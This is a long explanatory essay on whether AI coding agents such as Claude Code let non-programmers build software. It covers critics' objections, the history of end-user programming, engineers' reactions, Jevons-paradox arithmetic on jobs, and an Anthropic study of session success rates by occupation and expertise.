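Cory Doctorow, a novelist and critic of the technology industry, objects that the first working version is the easy part. His *Code is a liability (not an asset)* (Pluralistic, 2026) argues that what code can do is an asset, but the code itself is a liability because someone has to keep it working as the world around it changes. He distinguishes writing code, which means making something that runs well, from software engineering, which also means making something that "fails well" and that strangers can understand and repair.

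His best example is software that locates phones. When some apps could not locate a phone, they reported the middle of the area it might be in. This did little harm until people began using the same information to look for stolen phones. The apps had placed phones with unknown locations at the center of the United States, so furious strangers, some of them armed, turned up at a house in Kansas.

Doctorow makes an exception for isolated code, such as a script that converts one batch of files once, and says many personal projects are of this kind. He is describing software engineers there, but his reasoning also applies to Sam Hindes's laundry sorter, since nothing else depends on it. It applies less well to Casey Newton's website, which pulls in posts and podcast episodes from other services that may change.

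A personal project can also become software for other people, as Sarah Haggard's book list did when she opened it to the public. *The State of the Art in End-User Software Engineering* (Ko, Abraham and colleagues, 2011) defines end-user programming by its purpose, which is that people write a program mainly for themselves, whatever their skill. Once they intend others to use it, they have to plan for needs they do not share, and design and testing matter more.

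In *Good vibes, bad vendors*, Werdmuller applies the objection to organizations. He agrees that AI coding now works and recommends it to non-engineers for trying out ideas. But he writes that their prototypes "are not enduring software" and that non-engineers cannot simply hand them to engineers to support. He wants an engineer involved from the start to think about speed, security and upkeep.

Cherny answers that AI will take over the upkeep too. He told the Fortune conference that at Anthropic, Claude reviews new code and runs routines that keep improving existing code, while another product scans the code for security flaws. In a September passage that Willison (2026) quoted, Laurie Voss assumes that the costs of reviewing, fixing and operating software will collapse as the cost of writing it has. Finding out what people want and defining it precisely would then become "the whole job",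 which returns to Gorman's point.

Doctorow's statement that AI cannot do software engineering already looks too strong. Cherny's example is Bun, a program for running JavaScript, which its creator rewrote in another programming language in six days with Claude's help. Cherny estimated that the job would have taken a team of engineers about a year. But Lichtenberg cautions that the creator is an elite developer who knows Bun better than anyone. At Anthropic, too, a human still approves the code that Claude has reviewed. Cherny said in February that people could not yet be "totally hands-off", especially when many others run the program. A beginner has no such expert, so automated upkeep would have to work without one.

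Matuschak instead responds by defending the demonstration. He worked through 2025 with two designers who could program only a little. At the start of the year they had to persuade him to build their ideas, which made him a gatekeeper even when he wanted to help. By the end they were making elaborate prototypes themselves and developing them for weeks. Some ideas he had not understood in conversation made sense once he could try them. He adds that Bas Ording invented the iPhone's springy scrolling with hacked-together prototypes whose code never shipped. For people whose job is to invent things, a prototype can be the goal itself, but it is less useful to a shop owner who needs the program to be running next year.

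### Prices, limits and one company's decisions

Werdmuller also objects that Claude Code and its main rival, OpenAI's Codex, move power from independent developers back to large companies. Over recent decades, he argues, free and open tools gave these developers more power because they could run the tools on their own computers and change them. The companies behind Claude Code and Codex can raise prices or change their products, and he believes they are selling below cost. He estimates, from his own experiments and what colleagues tell him, that an engineer who relies on Claude Code every day is likely to spend hundreds of dollars a week.

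Someone on a $20 plan pays far less but reaches the usage limits sooner; The Atlantic's writer reached them twice in one evening. An engineer who lost access could keep working by hand, more slowly, while a beginner who cannot read the code could no longer change the program.

Werdmuller himself answers much of this objection. Source code is plain text, so a user can take it to another company's agent. Free tools such as Aider and Cline work with any model, including those an organization runs on its own machines, though most small organizations cannot afford powerful enough hardware. Non-programmers therefore don't have to depend on any single company, but they still need some AI to make changes.

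It also matters whether the finished program needs the AI to run. Newton's website will stay online if he cancels his Claude subscription. Joe Bacus, the welder, built connections that let Claude work with his business programs, so a price rise or an outage would affect his daily work.

People who use ordinary apps already depend on companies. Newton used to pay Squarespace and could change only what it allowed. Matuschak thinks coding agents can give such people more control over their tools, but in early 2026 he mostly saw non-programmers making dashboards, small automations and toys "at the periphery of their real work". He knew of no filmmakers who were using agents to reshape their editing software, where they may spend thousands of hours. To change how the main screen of such a complex program behaves, a filmmaker would have to recreate most of the program. Matuschak therefore wants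 software makers to build programs out of parts that users and their agents can safely replace.

### Earlier promises of programming for everyone

The technology industry has made this promise repeatedly since around 1960. Thorgeirsson and colleagues quote a description of COBOL, an early business language, as an English-language system "designed for non-professional programmers". Its commands resembled English, but banks and governments hired professionals to write it. Managers could perhaps follow a line of COBOL more easily than earlier code, but they still had to work out every step of the program.

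In *Application Development Without Programmers* (1982), James Martin promoted fourth-generation languages, in which the user describes the desired result, such as a sales report by region, and leaves the steps to the computer. These languages found lasting uses in databases and reports. But INPUT's 1985 market report *Fourth Generation Languages Update*, subtitled "Potential Unrealized", called the claims for them "all too familiar" to anyone who knew the history of programming languages.

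Spreadsheets came much closer to keeping the promise. Bonnie Nardi and James Miller explained in *The spreadsheet interface* (1990) why people with little or no training could use spreadsheets. The formula language offers a few operations that suit the task, and the grid lets users see and arrange their data. Users can ask for the sum of a column without writing the instructions for adding it up. People soon used spreadsheets for far more than the financial work their inventors had in mind, including handling scientific data and running small businesses.

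They also helped each other. *Bringing Design to Software*, which draws on Nardi's research, describes local experts from the financial world who wrote macros, or small automated routines, for other users. Newton got similar help from his boyfriend, who installed Claude Code for him.

By one measure, then, programming was already a mass activity. Scaffidi, Shaw and Myers projected in *Estimating the Numbers of End Users and End User Programmers* (2005) that more than 55 million people in American workplaces would use spreadsheets or databases in 2012. Ko and colleagues compared this with fewer than 3 million professional programmers and concluded that people trained in other fields wrote most programs. Not all of the 55 million wrote formulas, so the figure is an upper limit. Even so, Cherny's worldwide total of 50 million people who could code makes sense only if formulas do not count as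 code.

Wide access to programming through spreadsheets also brought risks. Ko and colleagues cite a Texas oil firm that lost millions of dollars in an acquisition because of an error in one formula. The firm's spreadsheet users could program, but without the testing and review that professionals rely on.

Visual Basic, which Microsoft introduced in 1991, let people draw windows and buttons on the screen, but they still had to write code to make the buttons do anything. Interaction designers used it for prototypes. Low-code tools later replaced much of that code with ready-made templates. According to *Low-Code and the Democratization of Programming*, published by O'Reilly, these tools became a multi-billion-dollar industry on the promise that anyone could create simple programs.

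Most of these tools widened access by limiting what the user could make. A spreadsheet works well for tables, and a template works well for the uses its designer expected. To make anything else, the user had to learn conventional programming or find someone who knew it. A coding agent accepts a description in ordinary language and can write and repair almost any kind of program, so the earlier disappointments are a poor guide to how far access can now spread.

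Coding agents have made programs easier for non-programmers to create but harder for them to inspect, and easy inspection was part of what made spreadsheets work. Someone who doubts a total in Excel can click on the cell and read a formula in terms they chose themselves. A vibe coder sees only the finished screen, and behind it may be thousands of lines of code that they cannot read.

### Where the two sides expect different results

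Each side accepts part of the other's argument. Doctorow accepts AI for isolated personal projects, and Fabisevich accepts that people will not be equally good at directing it. When Newton raised the criticism that coding also takes judgment and taste, Cherny called it "totally right" and said that coding was solved only for the kind he does, on fairly simple programs.

They still disagree about several matters of fact. If Gorman is right, people without training will keep failing because they don't describe precisely what they want, however good the models become, whereas Schmidt's view implies that their results should approach those of trained programmers. So it matters how often beginners get what they wanted, and whether the gap between them and trained programmers is closing.

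Cherny and Voss expect AI to take over the upkeep of software, while Werdmuller thinks an engineer must be involved from the start. The test is whether beginners' programs still work and are still safe months later, when other people depend on them. Cherny's comparison to the printing press also implies that programming will spread far beyond the technology industry, which should be visible in who uses these tools and for what. Werdmuller's fear about control would prove right if people like Bacus could no longer afford the AI their businesses now run on and could not switch to another company's.

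## What professional engineers felt, and why they disagreed

Professional programmers tried Claude Code over the same holidays as the beginners, and it did in minutes what they had spent years learning to do. Most of those who spoke to journalists liked it, though some were also frightened or sad. Their views matter to the democratization claim because, unlike beginners, they can judge the code, and because their living depends on other people needing them to write it.

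### Duca, Ubl, Dogan and Karpathy

Andrew Duca, who runs the tax-software company Awaken Tax, told Olson that Claude Code was amazing and scary. He said he had spent his whole life developing a skill that Claude Code had "literally one-shotted", meaning it got the work right on the first attempt. He thought it made him five times more productive. He had planned to hire software engineers but decided not to.

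Duca saw his skill as a programmer lose value, but he also saved on salaries as an employer. The factor of five is his guess about himself, but he did cancel the hiring. Olson also wrote that "some" users felt awe and then sadness when they realized the program could replicate a career's worth of expertise. He did not say how many, and Duca is the only one he quoted.

Malte Ubl of Vercel sounded happier. He told Olson he had finished a complex project in a week that would have taken him about a year without AI. He spent ten hours a day of his vacation building software and compared it to playing a slot machine in Las Vegas. A year's work in a week is a speedup of about fifty times, or ten times Duca's estimate, but the year was Ubl's own guess, since nobody did the project without AI. His company also hosts apps for people who use Claude Code, so the boom was good for its business.

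The most widely shared comparison came from Jaana Dogan, a principal engineer at Google responsible for the interface that lets other programs use its Gemini models. At the start of January she wrote on X that Google had been trying since the previous year to build distributed agent orchestrators, systems that coordinate many AI agents. When she described the problem to Claude Code, it generated in an hour what her team had built over that period. Willison (2026) quoted her post, which began "I'm not joking and this isn't funny," on 4 January.

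She qualified this almost at once. Her description was three paragraphs long and left out anything confidential, because Google allowed its staff to use Claude Code only on open-source projects. According to The Decoder's *Google engineer says Claude Code built in one hour what her team …* (2026), she explained on 4 January that Google had built several versions over the year, each with its own trade-offs and none clearly the best. Given the best surviving ideas, a coding agent could produce "a decent toy version" in about an hour. Her version was a useful starting point but not fit for real use. The quality still surprised her, because Claude Code had made good design recommendations that she had not asked for in detail.

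So in an hour, Claude Code did the part of the work that comes after a team knows what to build. Dogan stressed that learning which ideas last in a product takes years, and that rebuilding from that knowledge has become "totally trivial". Intelligencer's article opened with the comparison between a year and an hour but didn't mention there that the result was a toy version. Dogan also advised skeptics to try agents in a field they already know well, so that they can judge the result. A welder can judge a job estimate this way, but not the code that produced it.

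Andrej Karpathy changed his mind about AI agents within three months. In October 2025 he said, "They just don't work." In late December, as Business Today (2025) reported, he wrote that he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer" and compared the new tools to alien technology with no manual. A month later he said he had gone from writing about 80 percent of his code by hand in November to leaving about 80 percent to agents in December. He called this the biggest change to how he worked in roughly two decades of programming.

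The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"* covers a post in which Karpathy admitted that the change "hurts the ego a bit". He noticed that he was slowly losing the ability to write code by hand. He also warned that the coding agents' mistakes had become harder to see. The agents no longer made syntax errors, but they made wrong assumptions and kept building on them, or wrote 1,000 lines where 100 would do. He advised anyone whose code matters to "watch them like a hawk".

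In March, Karpathy was still uneasy. Fortune (2026) reported from a podcast interview that he felt nervous about not being at the forefront of the field and spoke of a "psychosis" over agents, although they had made his work and home life easier. He seems to have worried more about falling behind in a new skill than about an old one losing its value, which was Duca's worry.

### The result and the craft

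Ben Werdmuller offered an explanation for these differences around New Year, in a passage that Willison (2026) quoted on 2 January. He expected people who write code to split into an "outcome-driven" group, who are excited because they can test their work with users sooner, and a "process-driven" group, who find meaning in the engineering itself and are upset at losing it. The blogger Manton Reece had been saying much the same, and asked whether the art is the engineering work or the final product (Reece, 2026). In January, Karpathy made nearly the same distinction between engineers who mainly enjoy writing code and those who prefer building things.

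In *Grief and the AI Split*, which Willison (2026) quoted in March, Les Orchard wrote that the two camps used to sit next to each other, use the same editors and ship the same products. Few people noticed the difference between them because everyone had to write code by hand, whether or not they enjoyed it. Once an agent could write the code, he wrote, people had to choose whether to let it, and their choice showed why they programmed.

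The complaint about craft predates the excitement of January 2026. In April 2025, Lawson found Claude Code far more capable than he had expected, yet he wrote in *AI ambivalence* (2025) that generative AI "completely sucks out the joy of software development for me". He asked readers to imagine an artist at Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation studio, who has spent years perfecting a craft and loves the feeling of the brush. Since Lawson already thought the tool was good, a better model would not resolve his complaint and might make it worse.

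In *What do coders do after AI?*, Anil Dash (2026) calls this "a real grief" and compares it, with some hesitation, to the dying out of a human language. Dash, who has spent his career working with communities of programmers, divides them differently from Werdmuller. A larger and quieter group took up coding as a stable, well-paid job. The smaller group, to which he belongs, mostly started as children and still codes on nights and weekends. He expects employers to lay off many people in the first group, while members of the second may keep their jobs but no longer recognize them. On this account, programmers who care only about the result can welcome the tool and still lose their jobs.

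Dash also argues that AI leaves writers and artists with the drudgery but takes the drudgery away from coders, who keep "the human, soulful parts". Lawson would probably disagree, since for him writing code was the soulful part.

Not everyone who loves the craft rejects the agents. Andrew Montalenti, who founded a company that makes tools for developers, drafted an essay in January and revised it after more than 40 comments from programming colleagues. They wondered whether they had wasted years learning the intricacies of code, and feared that the craft had been "obliterated". In the published version, *Programming in 2026*, Montalenti (2026) shares their fear but says he is excited and having fun anyway. In an earlier post, *It's official*, Montalenti (2026) points to Mitchell Hashimoto, who created the programming tools Terraform and Ghostty. Hashimoto calls himself a software craftsman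 who builds things "for the love of the game", and he uses AI successfully. Werdmuller's distinction therefore describes what people miss better than it predicts whether they will use an agent.

In February, Simon Willison popularized a name for the dread, Deep Blue, which is also the name of the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. He was upset partly because programming had been an unusually open career. In a passage that Conffab reproduces, he wrote that a beginner needed only a laptop, an internet connection and "a lot of time and curiosity", not an expensive degree. If so, programming was already open to most people who had the time. Claude Code spared people like Sam Hindes, who made the laundry sorter, the months of study.

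Jeremy Scheff wrote what he called an obituary for programming, which Willison linked to. Scheff recalls being paid to solve tricky logic puzzles, and notes that even simple ones paid well because "regular people just couldn't do it". He is unusually frank that some of the job's pleasure and much of its pay came from other people's dependence on programmers. Beginners can't become less dependent on programmers without programmers losing some of both. Rob Stephenson, for example, had expected his map of New York to cost thousands of dollars, which a programmer would have earned.

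### Seventy interviews and three hundred survey responses

The engineers above either wrote in public or caught a reporter's attention, so they may have felt more strongly than most. Clive Thompson interviewed more than 70 developers at Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Apple and start-ups for *Coding After Coders*, published in The New York Times Magazine in March 2026. Slashdot's *Will AI Bring 'the End of Computer Programming As We Know It'?* quotes the article at length.

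Thompson was surprised by how many developers were happy to stop writing code by hand. Most said they still felt a thrill when a program worked. Kent Beck, a veteran programmer and author, was finishing more projects than ever and, like Ubl, compared the experience to a slot machine. A senior engineer at Amazon could now finish long-postponed jobs with a six-minute conversation.

A few regretted the change. An Apple engineer told Thompson that he had taken up programming out of passion and did not want to "outsource that passion". The developers who actively avoided AI seemed to be a small but intense group, and many of their reasons had nothing to do with craft. They objected to the energy the models use and to AI companies' training on copyrighted work. They suspected that firms would accumulate large amounts of bloated code, that bosses would use agents to threaten staff, and that programmers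 would come to rely on a handful of companies. Werdmuller also fears this reliance, although he recommends the tools.

Thomas Ptacek, a co-founder of the cloud company Fly.io, told Thompson that the holdouts were deluding themselves and that "you can watch the five stages of grief playing out". This might explain why someone insists that agents don't work, but it doesn't answer an objection to the agents' energy use, which applies even if they work perfectly.

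Thompson's interviews are good evidence of the range of opinion but cannot show how common each opinion was. He chose whom to interview, including prominent commentators such as Willison, Dash and Ptacek, and he reported "most" and "a few" instead of counts. He may also have heard too little criticism. The Apple engineer asked not to be named so he wouldn't get in trouble for criticizing his employer's embrace of AI. Willison (2026) took this as a reminder that companies may be keeping an unknown number of critics quiet.

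Some of the article's figures come from managers. AI was writing close to 100 percent of the code at the start-ups Thompson visited and not quite half at Google. Google's chief executive put the average gain in development speed there at 10 percent. If AI writes nearly half the code but speeds up the work by only a tenth, either typing was a small part of the job or checking the AI's code takes up much of the time saved. Ubl's fifty-fold gain came from a single project, where he could do as he liked.

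Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes about work and concentration, surveyed more than 300 developers that winter. *On AI Coding and Its Discontents* reports that most of them had moved from writing their own code to instructing agents. Newport gives no percentage and does not explain how he found the respondents, some of whom were probably his own readers. The result also doesn't show whether developers liked working this way, since some may use agents because their bosses insist.

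Newport's best evidence is a senior Silicon Valley engineer who wrote to him twice. In January, the engineer said he had been a skeptic until Claude Code changed his job overnight, and that a week's task now took him about two days. In the summer, he wrote that features he had made with Claude Code had crashed his company's product twice, and that his boss had told him he would lose his job if it happened again. The agent's code looked reasonable but had hidden bugs. Checking it meant understanding code he had not written, which is hard, and easy to skip when everyone is trying to work ten times faster. He had gone back to writing most of his code by hand, and used AI for narrow or annoying jobs such as writing tests.

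Newport says he hears similar stories from many others and concludes that software development is "a mess" on the inside. A few such stories can't support so broad a conclusion, and the developers who commented below his post disagreed with one another. One had loved using Claude Code to build a project of his own, but when he used it at work on complicated software for reinsurance contracts, he had to redo most of the changes. His biggest change worked for one case and broke all the others. Another had built many things with Claude Code since the start of the year, using OpenAI's Codex to review Claude's work. All of them were running fine, and a few were earning money.

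The first developer got into trouble with old, tangled code, while the second was mostly starting new projects. Non-programmers nearly always work on new projects, which are easier. A commenter who designs software but does not code had finally made the timer app he had wanted for years. He found the work fulfilling, while the professionals found it deflating.

A former manager who had returned to programming described fixing a difficult bug with Claude Fable and spending several days reviewing the code before he submitted it. The code easily passed his colleagues' strict review, but a week later he could barely explain the fix to his own manager. He had not gained the understanding he used to get from writing code himself, so he decided to go back to coding by hand. If careful reading was not enough for him, a vibe coder who reads none of the code will understand even less about why a program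 works.

Timothy B. Lee reached a middle position in *Sorry skeptics, AI really is changing the programming profession* (2026) after talking to more than a dozen programmers and their bosses. In February, he found that agents made the programmers more productive, but that people still had to make the large design decisions, write detailed instructions and check the code. Jim Muller, a former Google manager who now writes software for his two small companies, compared Claude Code to "a particularly reckless and nutty junior-level engineer" but still thought it had increased his productivity dramatically. Newer models have since replaced the ones these programmers were using.

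### More work or fewer jobs

Intelligencer wrote that the future "feels incredibly uncertain" for anyone in software development, in a passage Coleman quoted in The Week. It described optimists who thought the industry was about to experience the Jevons paradox, in which making a resource much cheaper to use raises demand so much that total use goes up. Others were "slipping into despair" after years of layoffs and of chief executives hinting to shareholders that AI would bring savings. Both groups assumed that programs would take fewer hours to write, but they disagreed about how many more programs people would then want.

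The paradox is named after William Stanley Jevons, who argued in *The Coal Question* (1865) that more efficient steam engines would lead Britain to burn more coal. In July 2024, Willison (2024) suggested that something similar might happen with programmers. If code became cheaper, demand for custom software might grow so much that companies would want more engineers, because each one could deliver more value for the same salary.

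Aaron Levie, who runs the cloud storage company Box, predicted that most AI use would eventually go to work that nobody does today, such as "software projects that wouldn't have been started". Willison (2025) quoted this in late December. Karpathy's experience fits the prediction. He said the main effect on him was being able to take on projects that had not been worth the effort, rather than speed. But Levie's prediction is about how much AI people will use, so it could come true even if the number of programmers falls.

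### The arithmetic of the Jevons argument

If Duca's estimate held everywhere, each unit of software would take a fifth of the labor it took before. The effect on total labor would depend on the price elasticity of demand, *e*, which is roughly the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1 percent. If *e* is constant and the price also falls to a fifth, people buy 5^*e* times as much software, so total labor changes by a factor of 5^*e* ÷ 5, or 5^(*e*−1).

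| Elasticity (*e*) | Software bought | Total labor | Jobs for every 100 before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.24 times as much | 0.45 times as much | 45 |
| 1 | 5 times as much | Unchanged | 100 |
| 1.5 | 11.2 times as much | 2.24 times as much | 224 |

The optimists are right about employment only if *e* is greater than 1. A boom in software wouldn't prove them right, because people buy more software in every row, including the one where more than half of the jobs disappear.

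The calculation assumes that the price of software falls by the same proportion as the labor needed per unit, which favors the optimists. The price also covers sales, support, servers and now AI fees, and a company with few competitors can keep the savings as profit. If labor per unit fell to a fifth but the price only halved, total labor would change by a factor of 2^*e* ÷ 5. With *e* at 1.5, there would be 57 jobs for every 100 today, compared with 224 in the table. Keeping all 100 would require an *e* of about 2.3.

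Duca's decision not to hire is consistent with either expectation, because a company can save on labor immediately, while lower prices may take years to attract customers.

### If the new software has no programmer

Stephan Schmidt (2026), who coaches chief technology officers, accepts in *Everyone Gets Jevons Paradox Wrong* that cheaper code will lead to far more software but denies that this will mean more developers. He argues that more steam engines meant more jobs in Jevons's time because every engine needed people to operate it, whereas new software no longer needs a programmer. He expects the largest wave of new software to come from restaurant owners, coaches and teachers who never employed developers and never will.

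If non-programmers make a share *s* of all the software in the table, the labor left for programmers changes by a factor of (1 − *s*) × 5^(*e*−1). Even if *e* is 1.5, programmers have less work than before once non-programmers make more than about 55 percent of the software.

That threshold applies only to programs that people would otherwise have paid for at the new, lower price. Simon's leaderboard for his kitchen handles took no work from anyone. But Casey Newton's website let him cancel Squarespace, which employs programmers, and Faye Bell's wallpaper calculator saved her from paying a software provider. The objection is therefore stronger when non-programmers stop buying standard software than when they build the family projects that journalists liked best.

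Schmidt offers himself as an example. He has built a newsletter tool, a system for managing his coaching clients and several other programs that only he uses, because subscribing to someone else's version no longer made sense. But he has more than 40 years of experience in software development. His tools show that one programmer can now replace several subscriptions, which may well reduce jobs, but they are poor evidence of what a restaurant owner will be able to build.

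David Jayatillake expects the meaning of "engineer" to change. In *Jevons Inversion*, he predicts that there will be more software engineers than ever, but that most won't think of themselves as engineers. He thinks areas such as high-performance computing will still need people who deeply understand what they are building, but that there will be fewer of them than there are software engineers today.

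Optimists can reply that software made by non-programmers creates work for programmers. In a survey from late summer 2025, before Opus 4.5, a developer with 20 years' experience said that agents are great when a non-technical person wants a demo, but that anything close to real use "requires a lot of supervision" (PPC Land). Mike Grouchy, whom Schmidt quotes, thinks the real danger is that organizations will have more software than they can safely run, secure and maintain. A manager who writes The AI Underwriter had expected to do more with the same number of people or fewer. Instead, everybody wanted prototypes and automations, and his programmers could not keep up with the requests even when they used Claude Code or Codex. He is only one manager, though, and he manages AI engineers, whose skills were in unusual demand.

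Hiring a programmer also gets cheaper, because programmers can use agents too. The workshop owner in the earlier example faced a bill of $1,640 for a week of a programmer's time. If an agent cut the work to a fifth, the bill would be $328, and the program would pay for itself in five and a half months instead of 27. The owner's homemade version costs $180 in time plus $20 a month for the subscription, so hiring would be cheaper after about seven months. This assumes that the programmer passes on the whole saving and that the owner can explain the job in almost no time. Even so, some people who could make their own software may reasonably pay someone else to do it.

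History also supports the optimists. Michael Becker of HackerRank, a company that tests programmers' skills, points out that the number of coders grew after each earlier wave of predictions that coding would die, according to Schmidt's summary. Most of those waves came from better tools for people who could already program, so they are weak evidence about beginners. Spreadsheets are a closer precedent. They let tens of millions of office workers do many tasks without a programmer, and the profession kept growing. But office workers turned to a programmer when they needed something a spreadsheet could not do, while people with a coding agent usually ask the agent again.

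## How often people without a coding background succeed

A workshop owner deciding whether to make a program with Claude Code or hire somebody needs to know how often people without a coding background end up with something that works. January's success stories alone could not establish that rate, but Anthropic can see the failures as well. The largest study of this is Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026), which covers about 400,000 sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026.

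A session is one conversation with Claude Code. In a typical session, the user writes about four messages, and each leads to about ten actions by the agent, such as reading a file or running a command. The study includes sessions in the terminal, in the desktop app and on Claude's website. It excludes sessions in another company's code editor and automated runs with nobody in the conversation.

### How a model judged the sessions

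Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the transcripts and answered a fixed set of questions about each one. Anthropic's researchers saw only totals for groups of users, so the results depend on what a model can infer from a conversation.

The model guessed the user's occupation from file names, the user's vocabulary, and documents such as contracts or clinical data, choosing from the 23 major groups in the US government's classification of occupations. Anthropic told it not to treat coding as evidence of a coding job, so a lawyer who builds a script to flag missing clauses in contracts counts as a lawyer. The model found enough clues to classify about 70 percent of sessions.

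The unclassified sessions matter for the democratization claim because, without them, the comparison of occupations probably underrepresents the home projects that journalists liked best. Nothing about a program that sorts three girls' laundry, for example, suggests that an assistant principal made it. The comparison mostly describes people using Claude Code for their jobs.

The model also rated the user's expertise at the task on a five-point scale from novice to expert. The rating was based on how precisely the user gave directions, what the user asked Claude to check, and whether the user corrected Claude more often than Claude corrected the user. On this scale, a senior engineer asking a first question about the programming language Rust is a beginner, while an accountant who has never used Python is an expert if they tell Claude exactly which rules a bookkeeping script must enforce and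 catch the case it gets wrong.

The model first classified each session as a success, partial success or failure, based on what the person set out to do. It then looked for hard evidence of success, such as passing tests, the user's explicit confirmation, or a commit (a saved record of a finished change to the project). Anthropic calls a session a verified success only if the model classified it as a success and found at least one such sign. The success figures exclude the 7.7 percent of sessions with no clear goal.

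### Software workers and everyone else

In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34 percent of the time, and people in other occupations 29 percent. They reached at least partial success 89 and 88 percent of the time, respectively. Each of the ten largest occupational groups came within seven points of the software workers.

Managers did slightly better than software workers on verified success. Directing people may be good practice for directing an agent. Anthropic also suggests that managers may be more likely to say when they got what they asked for, which the study counts as evidence of success.

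Success rates rose over the seven months for both software professionals and people in other occupations, but the gap between them stayed at five points. People outside software should be catching up if Douglas Schmidt is right that a plain description of the problem is now enough. They were already close to the professionals in October, and better models then helped both groups about equally.

However, people who work outside software may still know how to program. Scientists are among the largest groups in the study, and many have written code for years. The official classification also counts the heads of computing departments as managers. Suppose half of the people outside software can code and succeed as often as the professionals, at 34 percent. The other half would then need a success rate of 24 percent to produce the average of 29, and the gap between programmers and non-programmers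 would be ten points instead of five. Nobody knows the real proportion, so 29 percent cannot be taken as the success rate of people who cannot program.

### Novices at the task

The differences by expertise were larger. Users the model rated novices reached verified success in 15 percent of their sessions, compared with 28 to 33 percent for those it rated intermediate or higher. Novices reached at least partial success in 77 percent of sessions, compared with 91 to 92 percent for the others. These figures cover all kinds of sessions, including those that produced no code, and Anthropic adjusted them by comparing people who did the same kind of work, of similar value, on the same subject, in the same month. Most of the improvement came between novice and intermediate, so a working knowledge of the problem seems to bring most of the benefit of expertise.

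Novices also recovered less often than experts when something went wrong. Anthropic counts a session as troubled if it contains clear evidence of failure, such as an error, a failed test, repeated attempts at the same thing or a frustrated user. Novices reached verified success in 4 percent of these sessions, compared with 15 percent for experts. The experts' troubled sessions involved work worth about twice as much as the novices', so the experts were not getting stuck on easier tasks.

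Anthropic calls a troubled session abandoned if it failed and Claude wrote no code. That happened in 19 percent of novices' troubled sessions and in 5 to 7 percent of everyone else's. Novices failed to reach even partial success in about 40 percent of their troubled sessions, so Claude wrote no code in nearly half of those failures. Some of these novices may not have given up, because they could have tried again in another session.

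Anthropic concludes that domain expertise, not coding skill, makes people effective with Claude Code. The rating can't fully support this, because programming knowledge raises it too. Anthropic's example of an expert's request shows deep knowledge of a particular codebase and its technical environment.

The expertise rating also overlaps with the measure of success. Someone who tells Claude to run tests looks more expert, and passing tests provide the hard evidence required for verified success. Someone whose session goes badly may receive more corrections from Claude and so look more like a novice. Comparing similar tasks does not remove this overlap, because it arises within each session.

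In the study, an expert's message led to more work by Claude than a novice's, mostly because experts worked on different tasks and with different models. A novice's message typically set off about five actions and 600 words of output, while an expert's set off 12 actions and 3,200 words, or 2.4 times as many actions and more than five times as much text. When Anthropic controlled for the type and value of the work, the month, the user's occupation and the model, each of the four steps from novice to expert added only 9 percent more actions and 13 percent more text. Together, the four steps come to about 1.4 times the actions and 1.6 times the text.

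### What 100 sessions look like

The same results can look encouraging or dismal depending on the measure. The table shows what would happen in 100 sessions from each group. The two columns on occupation cover only sessions that produced code, while the two on expertise cover all sessions, so the 29 and the 15 are not directly comparable.

| Result | Software occupations | Other occupations | Novices at the task | Intermediate or higher |
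|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 34 | 29 | 15 | 28 to 33 |
| At least partial success, but not verified | 55 | 59 | 62 | 58 to 64 |
| Not even partial success | 11 | 12 | 23 | 8 to 9 |

A journalist could report that people outside software succeed 88 percent of the time, if partial success counts, or that they fall short 71 percent of the time, if the transcript must prove full success. Professionals fall short 66 percent of the time by the second standard, so the high rate is not specific to people outside software. Most sessions in every group are in the middle row, which covers those that meet the first standard but not the second.

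The gap between novices and more experienced users also depends on which outcome is measured. More experienced users reach verified success about twice as often as novices, but at least partial success only about 1.2 times as often. Novices fail completely 2.5 to 3 times as often as more experienced users.

A summary by Tech Jack Solutions, a technology website, makes the gap look much larger by mixing two measures. It gives experts a success rate of about 91 percent, which counts at least partial success, and novices a rate of about 15 percent, which counts only verified success. The rate of at least partial success is 91 or 92 percent for experts and 77 percent for novices, and the rate of verified success is 33 percent for experts and 15 percent for novices.

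Verified success can also understate or overstate how often people who do not program succeed. They may seldom write tests or make commits, so a program that works may leave no hard evidence. But if they tell Claude that the program is what they wanted, that counts as hard evidence even when the code has a fault they cannot see.

### What the sessions were for

Over the whole period, 25 percent of sessions were for building something new, 26 percent for fixing something broken, and 5 percent for testing code or coordinating other agents. Another 17 percent were for operating software, such as installing or monitoring it. Planning and studying existing systems accounted for 14 percent, and analyzing data and writing documents for 13 percent.

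Fixing broken code fell from 33 percent of sessions in October to 19 percent in April, while operating software rose from 14 to 21 percent. Data analysis and writing together rose from about 10 to 20 percent. Better models may have made fewer mistakes that needed a separate session to fix, or new users may have brought different work. Fewer such mistakes would especially help beginners, who have the most trouble with repairs, but the figures combine all users, so they don't show whether beginners needed fewer repair sessions.

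Anthropic also estimated what each task would cost on a freelance marketplace. The average estimated value of a session rose 27 percent over the seven months, and the average for sessions spent building something rose about 43 percent. Anthropic treats these prices as a rough way to compare tasks, not as real dollar values.

Outside software, the largest groups of users worked in business and finance; arts, design and media; management; and the sciences. The fastest-growing groups were managers, salespeople and lawyers. But a group can grow fast from a very small base, and some of the new users came for work that produces no software. A lawyer's use of Claude Code to summarize contracts, like Cowork's popularity, is evidence that agents are spreading through offices, but not that more people are making programs.

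Users made about 70 percent of the decisions about what to do and 20 percent of the decisions about how to do it, such as which files to change or which language to use. That fits Casey Newton's experience with his website. He chose the look and contents, and Claude chose nearly everything else.

### What happens after the session

Anthropic does not know whether anyone used the software afterward, and even a user who was delighted at the end of a session may have made a program that nobody opened again. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) cites research by Demirer and colleagues, who found more new applications across software marketplaces this year without a matching rise in total use. Many of the new programs may have few users. That would not make a private tool like Simon's kitchen leaderboard a failure, but such tools never reach a marketplace, so the finding is little evidence about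 them.

A session is also only part of a project. Newton needed half a day to add a blog to his site, and people may work on one program for weeks. Someone could have ten partly successful sessions and never finish the program. The study covers only people who had already installed Claude Code, so it leaves out those who were put off by the terminal or the price.

Anthropic sells the tool it was studying, and it used a Claude model to judge Claude's work. The company reports that the model's classifications matched those of a stronger reference model in most sessions, which still leaves room for many errors. It did not rely on people to check the classifications, because the sessions may be too long and complex for human labels to be treated as correct. Still, Anthropic published some unflattering results, including novices' low success rates and the high rate at which they gave up.

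### People making their first programs

Smaller studies can identify beginners more reliably because researchers asked participants about their background. These studies also show more clearly what "partial success" can mean.

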